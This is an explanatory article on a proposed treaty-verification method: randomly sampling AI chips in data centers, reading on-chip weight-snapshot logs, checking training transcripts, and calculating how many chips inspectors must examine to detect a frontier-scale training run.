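# Random sampling of AI chips in data-center inspections to detect large training runs

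## What is chip sampling in a data-center inspection, and why was it proposed?

Chip sampling is a proposed way to check that nobody has secretly trained a very large AI model. Inspectors would pick a random subset of the AI chips in a data center, find those chips in their racks, and read the records of past work stored on them. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed the idea in March 2023, and researchers have since developed it as a tool for laws or treaties that would forbid, cap or license the largest training runs. In late 2026 it is still at the stage of design and calculation. Governments and chipmakers inspect data centers to find out where chips are, but no reported inspection appears to have read what the chips computed.

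### Many chips, one run

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centers, or Google's TPU. Training a model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, thousands or millions of times, each time on a fresh batch of data. The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. An H100 can perform about 10^15 of these a second at its peak. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest training run it knows of took roughly 5×10^26 FLOP, which would take one H100 almost 16,000 years at peak speed.

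Developers therefore use many thousands of chips at once, both for speed and because the weights of a large model do not fit into one chip's memory. Engineers split the weights into shards, and each chip holds one shard and updates it after every training step, which requires very fast links between the chips. Training for longer is a partial substitute for using more chips. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training runs since 2018 to longer training times, and expects that if this trend ends, developers will have to add chips or accept slower growth after 2027.

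The resources used in a large training run are hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. Analysts can follow the construction of large data centers through satellite images and building permits, but they cannot see from outside what the computing is for. Shavit points out that a run that produces a harmless model and one that produces a dangerous model use the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. He compares this to uranium enrichment, where the same type of centrifuge can make fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb, depending on how its owner configures it and how long it runs.

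So inspectors have to look inside, but a large site holds too many chips to check them all. Shavit supposes that one inspector might check at least 1,000 chips a year. At 1,000 a year, a building with 200,000 chips would take 200 inspectors a full year.

A large run leaves traces on many chips, and inspectors need to find only one of them. An involved chip is one that worked on the forbidden run. Inspectors draw chips by serial number from a list called the declared inventory, and the involved share is the number of involved chips divided by the number on the list. If the involved share is 32% and examining an involved chip always reveals its involvement, ten chips drawn at random would all appear uninvolved only about 2% of the time. That is a strong assumption, because the probability that examining an involved chip reveals its involvement, called the chip sensitivity, will usually be below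 100%.

Shavit argues that a single chip can be enough to prove a training run that occupied tens of thousands, because of the shard in the chip's memory. A shard is a list of millions or billions of numbers, and the chance that another training process would produce the same list is negligible. An inspector who holds evidence of one shard can demand that the company account for it, and an honest account must give the history of the whole run, including its data, settings and total size. Shavit leaves open whether inspectors could reliably recognise a dishonest account.

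### Where the proposal came from

Shavit, then at Harvard University, named his paper after Chinchilla, a language model DeepMind had trained the year before. His design has three parts.

The first is a record on the chip. Its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, would interrupt the chip at random moments and copy the part of the model's weights in its memory, creating a weight snapshot. The company that runs the chip would keep the snapshot, and the chip would store only a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, without revealing the data. The moments have to be random because a company trying to cheat could otherwise learn the schedule and load innocuous weights just before each snapshot.

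The second part is a transcript of each training run, which the company would keep at the data center. It would contain the data in the order of use, the settings, and copies of the full model saved at intervals. The company would at first hand over only hashes of these. Later, the two parties would re-run selected stretches of the training to check whether the transcript leads to the snapshot from the chip. They would do this on a small group of machines that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The company's data and model would never leave those machines.

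The third part is a register of chips. Without one, a company could buy chips in secret, train on them, and leave them off the list it gives inspectors. Shavit thought a register was feasible because so few factories can make such chips that governments could count them at the source and track them from owner to owner. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could work at 14 nanometres or finer.

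Inspectors would examine chips in person to catch owners who have tampered with them. Chips could instead send in their hashes over the network with an attestation, a statement that identifies the chip and its firmware and is signed with a key built into the chip. Shavit thinks that might deter most companies. It would not stop a determined state, since an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections. But most such attacks damage the hardware, and the damage is hard to hide from someone who later examines the chip. An inspector would therefore match each sampled chip's serial number to the one requested, read out its stored hashes and compare them with the company's transcripts, and look for signs of tampering. This could happen in the data center, or the company could remove the server's storage drives and ship it to a neutral site, which might suit firms that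 do not want foreign inspectors in the building.

Shavit acknowledges that the design does not cover small training runs or runs on consumer graphics cards. Hundreds of thousands of data-center chips were already in circulation by 2023, many without the necessary security features. The method also addresses only the training of a forbidden model, and copies can spread undetected afterward.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) came out a month later. It cites Shavit's paper as concurrent work and takes up the political question of whether states would accept such inspections. Mauricio Baker, then at Stanford University, reviewed the record of treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest system of checks had no known major failure, but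 weaker, earlier systems did fail. The early system that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) ran for civilian nuclear material concentrated on the sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to a bomb while under inspection. Chip sampling has a similar weakness, because a random draw covers only the chips on the list.

Baker concludes that states could plausibly accept inspectors near their servers, as they did near their reactors and missile bases, if engineers first develop affordable ways to examine chips without exposing secrets, and if governments start early with a limited system that they can later extend. He concedes that the analogy is weakest on motive, because in 2023 governments gave the dangers of AI a fairly low priority and were likely to tolerate less cost and intrusion to address them.

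### Who checks whom

Shavit considered two settings for inspections. In the first, a government checks companies on its own territory. It can require them to keep records, as it does for financial transactions, and can fine or prosecute those that break the rules. In the second, states check each other under a treaty, directly or through an international body. This has a precedent in the START treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in return for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits. In both settings, "operator" means the party being checked and "inspector" means the party doing the checking.

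The second setting is much harder. A state has professional hackers and may have influence over a chip designer or a factory. It can also order several firms to each lend a few chips to a single run, so that only a small share of any one firm's chips is involved.

In both settings Shavit assumes that the operator is what cryptographers call a "covert adversary". Such an operator may gain from breaking the rule, but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. Inspectors therefore need only make detection likely enough to deter cheating, not make cheating impossible. The likelihood required depends on what the operator stands to gain and what it would suffer if caught. Refusing to let inspectors see a chip counts against the operator, as it would in a financial audit. Sampling does not restrain a state that expels the inspectors and trains openly, because the assumption does not cover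 that case. Shavit allows that a covert adversary might use twice the computing power of the original run if that would produce a convincing set of false records.

### What exists in late 2026

Current data-center inspections help enforce export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and its officials want to know whether chips sold elsewhere are still where they should be. In June 2025, Commerce Department agents and Singaporean authorities visited Megaspeed, a data-center company based in Singapore, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The department calls such a visit an "on-site, in-person, end-use check", according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). The visit to Megaspeed led to a criminal investigation; the company says its business is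 lawful.

Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would also check customers' sites after delivery and require some overseas cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. It verifies a chip's location, authenticity and operational status, but sends nothing directly to Nvidia. It also cannot identify smuggled chips by itself, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, which cites TechCrunch. A House committee has passed the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require location tracking for exported chips. The Senate's defense bill includes a companion version, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions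 In Data Center Operations*.

None of this shows what the chips compute. This matters because a customer in another country can rent a chip without moving it. In a letter of November 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. If the reports are right, an inspector with a list of serial numbers could have found every one of those chips in its proper rack. The Commerce Department has since extended its controls to this kind of remote use, which is harder to check by counting hardware.

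The tools for reading usage records are not ready yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the research organisation RAND, describes six independent ways to verify a treaty: security features inside the chip, taps on the network between chips, sensors for quantities such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and espionage. Logs that inspectors read from sampled chips fall under the first of these. According to the paper, many of the technologies have not been built or stress-tested, and those in and around the chip could probably be circumvented until research advances considerably. David (in Somerville) reaches the same view in a forum post of 1 December 2026, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, though he says he is not an expert. He thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting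 data centers down, and that verification tools would allow them to be switched back on.

### The reference case

The remaining calculations use one example, a run of 5×10^26 FLOP on 64,300 chips for 90 days in a facility of 200,000 chips, so the involved share is 32%. Each chip is an H100 working at its peak of 10^15 FLOP per second. The run's size is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The facility's size is that of Colossus, xAI's Memphis site, which had 200,000 GPUs when BigDATAwire (2025) reported on it.

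Real training runs don't keep every chip at peak performance. Epoch AI's 246 million H100-hours equal about 114,000 chips running for 90 days, or 57% of Colossus, so the reference case is harder for inspectors to detect than the run that inspired it. Both estimates are rough because Epoch AI bases them largely on public statements from xAI, which Epoch AI calls vague, and on assumptions about how much xAI scaled up from its previous model.

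These figures are also becoming dated. Grok 4 was still the largest known run in Epoch AI's summary of September 2026, but developers seldom publish such figures, and the same summary estimates that frontier runs grow about fivefold a year. On that trend, a leading run one year after Grok 4 would take some 2.5×10^27 FLOP, or about 320,000 H100s at peak speed for 90 days, which is more than Colossus had. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since Colossus opened in August 2024, and one site it lists equals roughly 700,000 H100s. The larger run would use 46% of that site's capacity, not far from the shares above. A run of 5×10^26 FLOP, the old size, would be much harder to find there because it would involve only 9% of the chips, and inspectors would have to examine about four times as many to have the same chance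 of catching it.

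## What can the records on a single chip reveal about a training run?

Suppose inspectors have drawn one serial number from the 200,000 in the reference case. Nobody appears to have carried out such an inspection, so this account is based on Shavit's design and on later experiments with parts of it.

Before the visit, the operator reports the hashes stored on its chips, along with hashed records of the training runs that produced them. To test whether the operator reported honestly, the inspector first checks the serial number, which manufacturers often burn into the chip so that it can be read electronically as well as by eye. If the number matches and is not a fake, this is the randomly selected chip and the operator has not secretly resold it. The inspector then compares the stored hashes with the report, and the operator would need a very good explanation for any that are missing from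 it. Last, the inspector looks for tampering with the chip and with the mechanism that makes it reject unapproved firmware, because an operator who had defeated that mechanism could have switched off the logging.

### Snapshots at random moments

The log consists of hashes of weight snapshots. At each tick of the chip's clock, there is a tiny probability that the firmware will pause the chip while it takes a snapshot and stores the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, the chip could sign the hash, send it to a server that the inspectors trust, and resume work only when the server acknowledges receipt. That would not work in a data center with no outside connection.

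If the firmware takes snapshots at random times, averaging f a day, and a chip works on the run for t days, the chance that the chip holds at least one snapshot from the run is 1 − e^(−ft). This follows from dividing the t days into n very short intervals. The chance of a snapshot in any one interval is ft/n, so the chance of none in all n intervals is (1 − ft/n)^n, which approaches e^(−ft) as the intervals get shorter.

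Shavit uses f = 0.1 in his examples, or one snapshot every ten days on average. At that rate, the chance that a chip in the run has logged at least one snapshot is 50% after a week and 95% after 30 days. In the reference case, a 90-day run, it is 99.99%, and only about eight of the 64,300 chips involved would have an empty log.

Snapshots can slow a training run, because its chips work in step and the others may have to wait while one pauses. With f = 0.1, the 64,300 chips would take 6,430 snapshots a day, or one every 13 seconds. If each one held up the whole run for a second, the run would lose 7% of its time. Snapshots can be less frequent in a long run. At a third of the rate, 95% of the chips would still hold a snapshot after 90 days, and the loss would fall to about 2.5%.

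If the law forbids runs above 2.5×10^26 FLOP, a snapshot from the first half of the reference run looks the same as one from a legal run that the operator stopped before the limit. Shavit therefore only promises to detect runs at least twice as large as the limit, and counts only snapshots taken after a run has passed the limit. The reference run continues for 45 days after that point, and a chip used in the run has a 98.9% chance of holding a snapshot from those days.

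### From a hash to evidence

A hash commits the operator to one shard, because in practice only the original shard will produce the same hash. The inspector cannot learn anything about the model from the hash alone, but can ask for the shard and then for the transcript of the run that created it. Operators would have to keep transcripts of small runs too, because the inspector cannot tell from one shard whether the model was trained on 50 chips or 50,000. This may be the most annoying part of the scheme for a company that runs thousands of small experiments.

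The two sides check the transcript on a trusted cluster, a set of isolated machines that would have no permanent storage. A neutral party could run the cluster, or the two sides could guard it together. The inspector gives it the hashes that the operator reported earlier, and the operator loads the actual data. The cluster hashes the data again to confirm that nothing has changed. It then starts from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the full model, repeats a stretch of the training, and compares part of the result with the shard from the chip. It reports only whether the check succeeded.

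The inspector can choose at random which stretches to re-run. If 10% of the stretches are false, re-running 30 gives a 96% chance of catching at least one false one.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". This infrastructure may also have to be larger than the small group of machines Shavit has in mind. One of the less demanding sets of published tests uses about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. For the reference case, that would occupy about 840 H100s for 90 days, not counting any repeated training. Shavit adds that each type of chip may need its own cluster to avoid compatibility problems.

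### Why a true history is hard to prove

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of checking a model's history by repeating parts of it. The method was designed for ownership disputes, in which a company needs to prove that it trained a model someone else claims to own. The trainer hands over the starting weights, the order of the data and a series of checkpoints, and a verifier repeats some of the steps between checkpoints. A thief may have the final weights and even the training data, but would have to work backward to reconstruct this history. Jia and colleagues argued that this takes at least as much computing as honest training, so forging a proof would be pointless.

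*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that other researchers soon found forgeries that take less computation, and it lists a robust proof of learning among the unsolved problems. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes several. A forger can choose starting weights close to the finished model and claim they are random, construct or reorder data so that each training step moves the weights in the direction the forger wants, or join the beginning of one run to the end of another.

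Chip inspections need an even harder kind of proof, which Shavit calls a proof of training transcript. The operator who trained the forbidden model has the true history and wants to forge another, with different data or settings, that ends in the same shard. It may also be willing to use more computation on the forgery than it used on the run, so the inspector can't rely on forgery taking more computation than training. A good protocol would take little computation to run and an extremely large amount to fool, but nobody has proved that any protocol meets both conditions.

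Shavit suggests several rules that would make it harder for an operator to forge a training history. Every run would have to start from weights that a public random number generator produces from a short seed, so an operator could not present one long run as a series of short ones. The chip would also log a hash of the data and settings before training starts. The operator does not yet know when the snapshots will come or what the weights will be, and so cannot prepare a false history to match them. Inspectors could keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does, so the operator would have to commit to an account of the run without knowing how they will examine it.

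Choi and colleagues tested their own defenses, which rely on a language model briefly remembering the text it has just trained on. At each checkpoint, the model should do unusually well on the text that the transcript lists for the preceding stretch of training. In experiments mainly on a small, 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, checking 1% of the data was enough to expose invented checkpoints. Where the researchers had joined two runs together, the model's memory of earlier text ended.

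The memory test did not catch undeclared extra data, because the inspector has no copy of that data to test. However, the extra data caused a suspicious jump in the weights, and repeating that stretch of training exposed it. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few places would still escape detection. A run that hides a few batches of data is about as large as its operator claims, so inspectors could still enforce a limit on size. They might not be able to enforce a ban on certain kinds of training data.

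### Where this research stands in 2026

Repeating an ordinary training run seldom gives exactly the same result. Computers round each sum, so the order in which a chip adds a long list of numbers affects the last digits, and different chips use different orders. Inspectors therefore have to accept results that are close but not identical, which gives a forger some room to falsify them.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed that slack by fixing the order of every sum. The team, from the company Gensyn, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 H100s in about a month. Anyone can repeat any step on a single machine, even one with a different type of chip, and get the same result to the last bit. By the team's own figures, training this way had an overhead of about 400% compared with ordinary optimised software. Shavit thought that operators would accept an overhead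 of 1% far more readily than one of 20%.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method with much lower overhead. The software computes a short fingerprint of the weights at every training step, adds it to a chain of signed records, and repeats a few randomly chosen steps. With a model of 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. But Liu and Sharma designed the method to help researchers trust each other's results, and they assume that the trainer cannot forge or alter a disguised program that runs alongside the training. That is a reasonable assumption about an academic rival but a poor one about a state that owns the data center.

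*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies a similar idea to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The trainer seals the record before a random draw decides which steps the verifier will repeat. In one test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the verifier drew ten steps, passed seven, and stopped at the eighth. The training took six minutes.

All of these are far from frontier scale. By Gensyn's figures, OPEN-1B took around 6×10^21 FLOP of useful work, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the reference run. In principle, an operator could instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had done a computation correctly without revealing the data, so it wouldn't need a trusted cluster. Liu and Sharma describe these methods as usually too slow, and cite one that takes just under a second per training step for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size,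 one step for a trillion-parameter model would take about a day.

### Reinforcement learning and other awkward cases

The operator must commit to its training data in advance, but it can't do this for reinforcement learning, because the model produces that data during training by attempting tasks and learning from how well each attempt went. The method of Choi and colleagues can handle data that arrives in large batches, as long as the operator fixes each batch before training on it, but it excludes reinforcement learning. This is a serious gap, because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to teach their best models to reason and use software. Inspectors could still check the part of a run that used a fixed body of text, but the operator would have more freedom to make up a history for the rest.

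The firmware also has to locate the weights, which different training programs put in different parts of the chip's memory. Shavit suggests two solutions. The operator could declare the location, and the chip would save a copy of the running program with each snapshot so that inspectors could check the claim later. Or chips could run only training programs approved by a trusted server, much as iPhones run only approved apps. The second option is more invasive, since it gives whoever controls the server a veto over the operator's work. Baker and colleagues list locating the weights as an open research question, because an operator may write its program to disguise where they are.

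Many chips are never used for training. A chip that serves a finished model to customers is easier to check because, like a training chip, it holds weights, which inspectors could match to a declared training run. Those weights should stay the same between snapshots, whereas weights in training change constantly. Climate simulations and other scientific programs have no weights to match, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell them from training. Until there is one, he would exempt some chips from logging, so finding no violations in a sample would provide no evidence about those chips.

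Software that recognises training from power use and network traffic might help. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that such classifiers have identified training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Inspectors mainly need to catch operators who try to disguise training as other work, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against them.

### Attacks on the chip

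Shavit argues that physical tampering usually leaves damage an inspector can find. This is more convincing for attacks that open up the chip than for attacks that steal its signing key by measuring signals such as its power use. The second kind may leave no mark, and an operator with the key could sign a false log.

An operator might also delay installing the approved firmware until shortly before a visit, so chips would have to attest to their firmware well before an inspection and block any return to older versions. It is harder to deal with a chipmaker that sides with the operator and signs firmware with a hidden way to disable the logging. Shavit recommends open-source designs for the security parts of the chip, which a suspicious government could examine. But a published design does not prove that the installed chip follows it, and Baker and colleagues treat comparing a scanned chip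 with its design as another open problem. Ansari argues for hardware that shows evidence of tampering, as in IAEA verification, because hardware that no state could tamper with is too much to ask.

### What current chips can and cannot do

Some of the technology that on-chip records would rely on exists because customers wanted it for ordinary security. Baker and colleagues describe some versions of secure boot and Confidential Computing as already commonplace. Secure boot stops a chip from running unapproved firmware. Confidential Computing shields a customer's data from the owner of the machine and relies on attestation. Chipmakers have also used firmware to restrict what customers do with their chips. Shavit notes that Nvidia once limited cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards this way.

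The H100 has counters that track its floating-point operations, memory accesses and power use. Ansari points out that Nvidia built them for debugging and that software can reach them through the firmware. He rates them as the weakest option against an operator who wants to cheat.

No current chip appears to log weight snapshots. Ansari reports that a related idea, tamper-resistant counting of operations on the chip, has no working prototype, and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into widespread use. If snapshot logging took as long and work began now, it would be common in data centers between 2032 and 2034.

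Some researchers would rather not rely on the chip at all. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would capture a whole cluster's traffic from outside for later checks. The device is only a schematic design so far.

### Chip sensitivity

Inspectors need one number, the chip sensitivity, to decide how many chips to examine. It is roughly the product of three probabilities: that the chip logged a useful snapshot, that the inspector gets a genuine log or notices interference with it, and that the transcript check exposes a false history. Only the first comes from a formula, and it is about 99% in the reference case. Nobody has measured the other two. If those were each 70%, for illustration, the chip sensitivity would be just under 50%.

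Inspectors can make up for low sensitivity by checking more chips. Suppose sensitivity is 50% because each chip involved in the run has an independent 50% chance of revealing it. If 32% of the chips are involved, each chip drawn has a 16% chance of revealing the run, and a sample of twenty will reveal it 97% of the time.

Inspecting more chips makes up for low sensitivity only if the failures are independent from chip to chip. Missed snapshots are independent because each chip's interruptions are random. But a hidden flaw in the firmware would affect every chip that runs it, and a forged transcript good enough to explain one shard would probably explain the others from the same run. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the operator has found a trick that defeats every inspection, and that otherwise every inspection succeeds. The sensitivity for a single chip is then 50%, and the detection probability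 stays at 50% whether inspectors examine twenty chips or all 200,000.

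## How many chips must be examined to catch a frontier-scale run?

Baker recommends that inspectors rely heavily on random sampling wherever it gives them a high probability of detecting violations. For a run like the reference case, inspectors who examine six of the 200,000 chips at random have a 90% chance of catching the run, and examining twelve raises the chance to 99%. These figures are calculated, and they assume that examining an involved chip always reveals its involvement.

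The number of chips inspectors must examine (n) depends on the involved share (φ), the chip sensitivity (q), and the detection probability they want (p).

### The exact chance of missing the run

Suppose the declared inventory lists N chips, of which d worked on the forbidden run, and suppose for now that q is 100%. The inspectors miss the run only if every chip they draw comes from the other N − d. The first chip is uninvolved with probability (N − d)/N. If it is, N − 1 chips remain, of which N − d − 1 are uninvolved, so the second is also uninvolved with probability (N − d − 1)/(N − 1). The chance of missing the run with n chips is the product of n such fractions:

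(N − d)/N × (N − d − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − d − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

If three of ten chips took part in a training run, a random sample of two misses the run with probability 7/10 × 6/9, or 47%. This probability comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which applies to random draws from a limited stock without replacement. Wendelberger's *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* uses the same formula to plan checks of nuclear material at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

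In the reference case, N is 200,000 and d is 64,300, so each fraction is very close to 0.6785. The chance of missing every involved chip is 14.4% with five chips and 9.8% with six, so six is the fewest that give at least a 90% chance of detection. Eleven chips give a 98.6% chance and twelve give 99.05%. To be certain of finding an involved chip, inspectors would have to examine 135,701, because the first 135,700 could all be uninvolved.

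### A formula for the sample size

The exact product cannot be rearranged to give n directly, so a computer has to try one value after another. A small change makes the problem easier. If inspectors put each chip back before drawing the next, every draw has the same chance, φq, of finding an involved chip that reveals the run. All n draws then fail with probability (1 − φq)^n. The inspectors want this to be no more than 1 − p. Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − φq), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

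n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − φq)

rounded up to a whole chip. Real inspectors would not put chips back, since examining the same chip twice is a waste of time. Each uninvolved chip they set aside makes the remaining list slightly richer in involved ones, so the formula asks for a few chips too many if it errs at all. In the reference case the effect is negligible. After five uninvolved chips, the involved share has risen from 32.150% to 32.151%.

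The International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), a standard for inspecting plant shipments for pests, allows the simpler calculation when the sample is less than 5% of the lot. It also includes an equivalent of chip sensitivity, called the efficacy of detection. An inspector may open an infested box and still miss the insect, so the standard warns against assuming 100% efficacy and gives 80% as an example.

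For small shares there is an even simpler version. When φq is small, ln(1 − φq) is almost exactly −φq, and so

n ≈ −ln(1 − p) / (φq)

An inspector can estimate how many chips to examine by dividing a constant by the share of chips that would reveal the run. The constant is 2.3 for a 90% chance of detection, 3.0 for 95% and 4.6 for 99%. This rule always overestimates, but the excess is trivial when the share is small. At a share of 1%, the rule gives 300 chips for a 95% chance and the formula gives 299. The excess is noticeable when the share is large. In the reference case, the rule gives 8 and 15 chips where 6 and 12 are enough.

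The logarithm also means that each tenfold cut in the chance of a miss takes the same number of extra chips, about six in the reference case. Thirty-six chips would bring the chance of a miss below one in a million if failures are independent from chip to chip.

### Why the size of the facility hardly matters

The simple formula contains the involved share but not the number of chips in the facility. The exact calculation confirms that the number makes little difference once the share is fixed. If 1% of chips are involved and each of them would reveal the run, inspectors need the following samples:

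| Chips on the list | Involved chips | 90% detection | 95% detection | 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 205 | 258 | 368 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 227 | 294 | 448 |
| 200,000 | 2,000 | 229 | 298 | 458 |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 230 | 299 | 459 |

The list grows ten thousandfold from the first row to the last, but the sample needed for 95% detection grows by only 41 chips. The simple formula gives the last row exactly. Wendelberger's tables for nuclear inventories level off in the same way. To detect a 3% defect rate with 95% confidence, an inspector must check 63 of 100 items, 94 of 1,000, and 99 of either 15,000 or 10 million.

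Inspecting a fixed percentage of chips is therefore a poor rule, as the International Plant Protection Convention notes for plant inspections. Suppose a treaty required inspectors to examine 1% of the chips in every facility, and 1% of the chips were used for the training run. In a facility with 1,000 chips, inspectors would examine 10 and have less than a 10% chance of finding the run. In one with 200,000 chips, they would examine 2,000 and have about a two-in-a-billion chance of missing it.

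Small lists need the exact calculation. Darby (2010), in *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability*, checked two methods that Sandia National Laboratories had used to decide how many nuclear weapons to test. Showing with 90% confidence that at least 95% of a stock of 100 weapons worked required testing 37 of them. One of the methods gave 32, because it in effect counted one more faulty weapon than the problem specified. The two methods agree for a stock of several thousand. This kind of error is unlikely to matter for frontier-scale training, since 100 H100s would need about 158 years to do the reference run.

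The size of the facility does matter if the size of the run is fixed, because the run then uses a smaller share of the chips in a larger facility. If inspectors don't know which data center to visit and must sample from a national list of 10 million chips, the run's 64,300 chips make up 0.64% of the list. The inspectors then need to examine 357 chips for a 90% chance of catching the run and 714 for a 99% chance, about sixty times as many as for the single facility. At a site with 700,000 H100s, roughly the largest that Epoch AI lists, they would need 24 and 48.

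Even 714 chips would be a modest number to examine in one place, but a random sample from a national list would be spread over many data centers. Sampling whole racks would reduce travel, but chips in the same rack often do the same job, so they add less information than the same number of chips sampled individually.

### The nuclear inspectors' formula

The IAEA has a similar problem with containers of uranium and plutonium. A state can record a container as full after taking out its contents, and inspectors have time to test only some containers. IAEA (1982) gives this formula in its statistical manual for inspections:

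n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

N is the number of containers in a group of similar ones, and β is the probability of missing the diversion, which is 1 − p in the notation above. The number of falsified containers, d, is the amount of material that inspectors want to be sure of detecting divided by the average amount in a container. This assumes that the state empties each falsified container completely, which lets it falsify as few as possible. Shavit similarly assumes that every chip in the run works on it at full speed.

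Each falsified container is left out of the sample with probability 1 − n/N. If these omissions were independent, inspectors would miss all d falsified containers with probability (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. In fact, leaving one container out makes the next slightly more likely to be sampled, so the formula gives a slightly larger sample than necessary.

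In one of the manual's examples, a factory has 12,000 containers with 20 kilograms of uranium in each, and inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kilograms. A state would have to empty 75 containers to take that much, and the formula gives a sample of 470.

Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, checked the approximate formula against the exact calculation. Both worked at the IAEA, which was reviewing its statistical methods. In every case relevant to nuclear safeguards, the exact calculation gave the same sample size or one smaller by at most three. They consider the exact version attractive where samples are expensive, since it never requires a larger sample and is only slightly harder to calculate.

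For the reference case, the IAEA formula gives 8 chips for 90% and 15 for 99%, two and three more than necessary. These gaps fall within the range that Krieger and Burr found, but they are large for such small samples. According to the manual, the formula overestimates when the falsified items are a large share of the total, and here they are a third. The manual also gives a closer approximation, n = ½(1 − β^(1/d))(2N − d + 1), which yields 6.01 and 12.02 for the reference case. Inspectors must round these up to 7 and 13, still one more than necessary in each case. When a run occupies much of a facility, it is simplest to calculate the exact product, which takes a few seconds on a pocket calculator for samples this small.

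### Shavit's formula

None of these formulas mentions time. An inspector visiting after the event needs to know only which chips were involved and whether they still show it. Shavit wanted to know how many chips inspectors would have to examine month after month, without any prior suspicion, so he built the length of the run and the rate of snapshots into his formula:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−fT_m)))] × (T_m/T)

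The symbols have these meanings:

- s is the number of chips that inspectors examine in each monitoring period.
- p is the detection probability they want.
- H is the size of run above which the rules apply, in FLOP.
- a is the number of FLOP that one chip can do in a day.
- T is the length of the training run in days.
- C is the number of chips that the operator owns.
- f is the average number of weight snapshots that a chip logs per day.
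- T_m is the length of a monitoring period in days, and also the longest time the inspectors are willing to wait after the run ends before they catch it.

This is the simple formula with φ and q written out in full. One chip can do aT FLOP during the run, so the operator needs at least H/(aT) chips, and dividing by C gives the share of chips involved. The expression 1 − e^(−fT_m) is the chance that a chip working for one monitoring period logs at least one snapshot, and it replaces chip sensitivity. Shavit therefore assumes that inspectors always recognize tampered logs and forged training histories.

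The last factor, T_m/T, spreads the sampling over several visits. If a run lasts three monitoring periods, inspectors draw three samples during it, so each can be a third the size that one sample would need to be.

Suppose inspectors want a 90% chance of catching the second half of the reference run, which lasts 45 days. If they visit every 45 days, the formula gives 7 chips per visit. That is one more than in the earlier answer because 1.1% of the involved chips would log no snapshot in that time, which leaves six chips with a detection probability of 89.9%. If they visit every 15 days, they need 3 chips per visit. This raises the yearly total from 57 chips to 73, but the inspectors may discover the run while it is still in progress.

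The formula underestimates the detection probability when there are several visits. It uses the snapshot probability for a single monitoring period at every visit, but a chip that has worked for 45 days is more likely to hold a snapshot than one that has worked for 15. If inspectors examine 3 chips on each of days 15, 30 and 45, the detection probability is about 95%, rather than the 90% the formula gives.

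### Why the guarantee starts at twice the limit

In Shavit's formula, H is both the legal limit on a run's computation and the amount of computation a run must do beyond that limit before the formula applies. The extra computation is needed because snapshots taken before a run passes the limit can't show a violation. A run that stops just past H therefore has almost no time to leave an incriminating snapshot.

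The chance of detection falls off gradually below 2H. Suppose the limit is 2.5×10^26 FLOP and an operator exceeds it by 10% on the 64,300 chips of the reference case. The forbidden part lasts four and a half days, and 36% of the chips log a snapshot in that time. Inspectors need to sample 19 chips for a 90% chance of finding one of these. If the operator exceeds the limit by only 1%, inspectors need 162. These samples are small because a third of the facility's chips are involved. If inspectors sampled from the national list of 10 million chips instead, they would need more than 8,000 for the same chance of catching the 1% violation.

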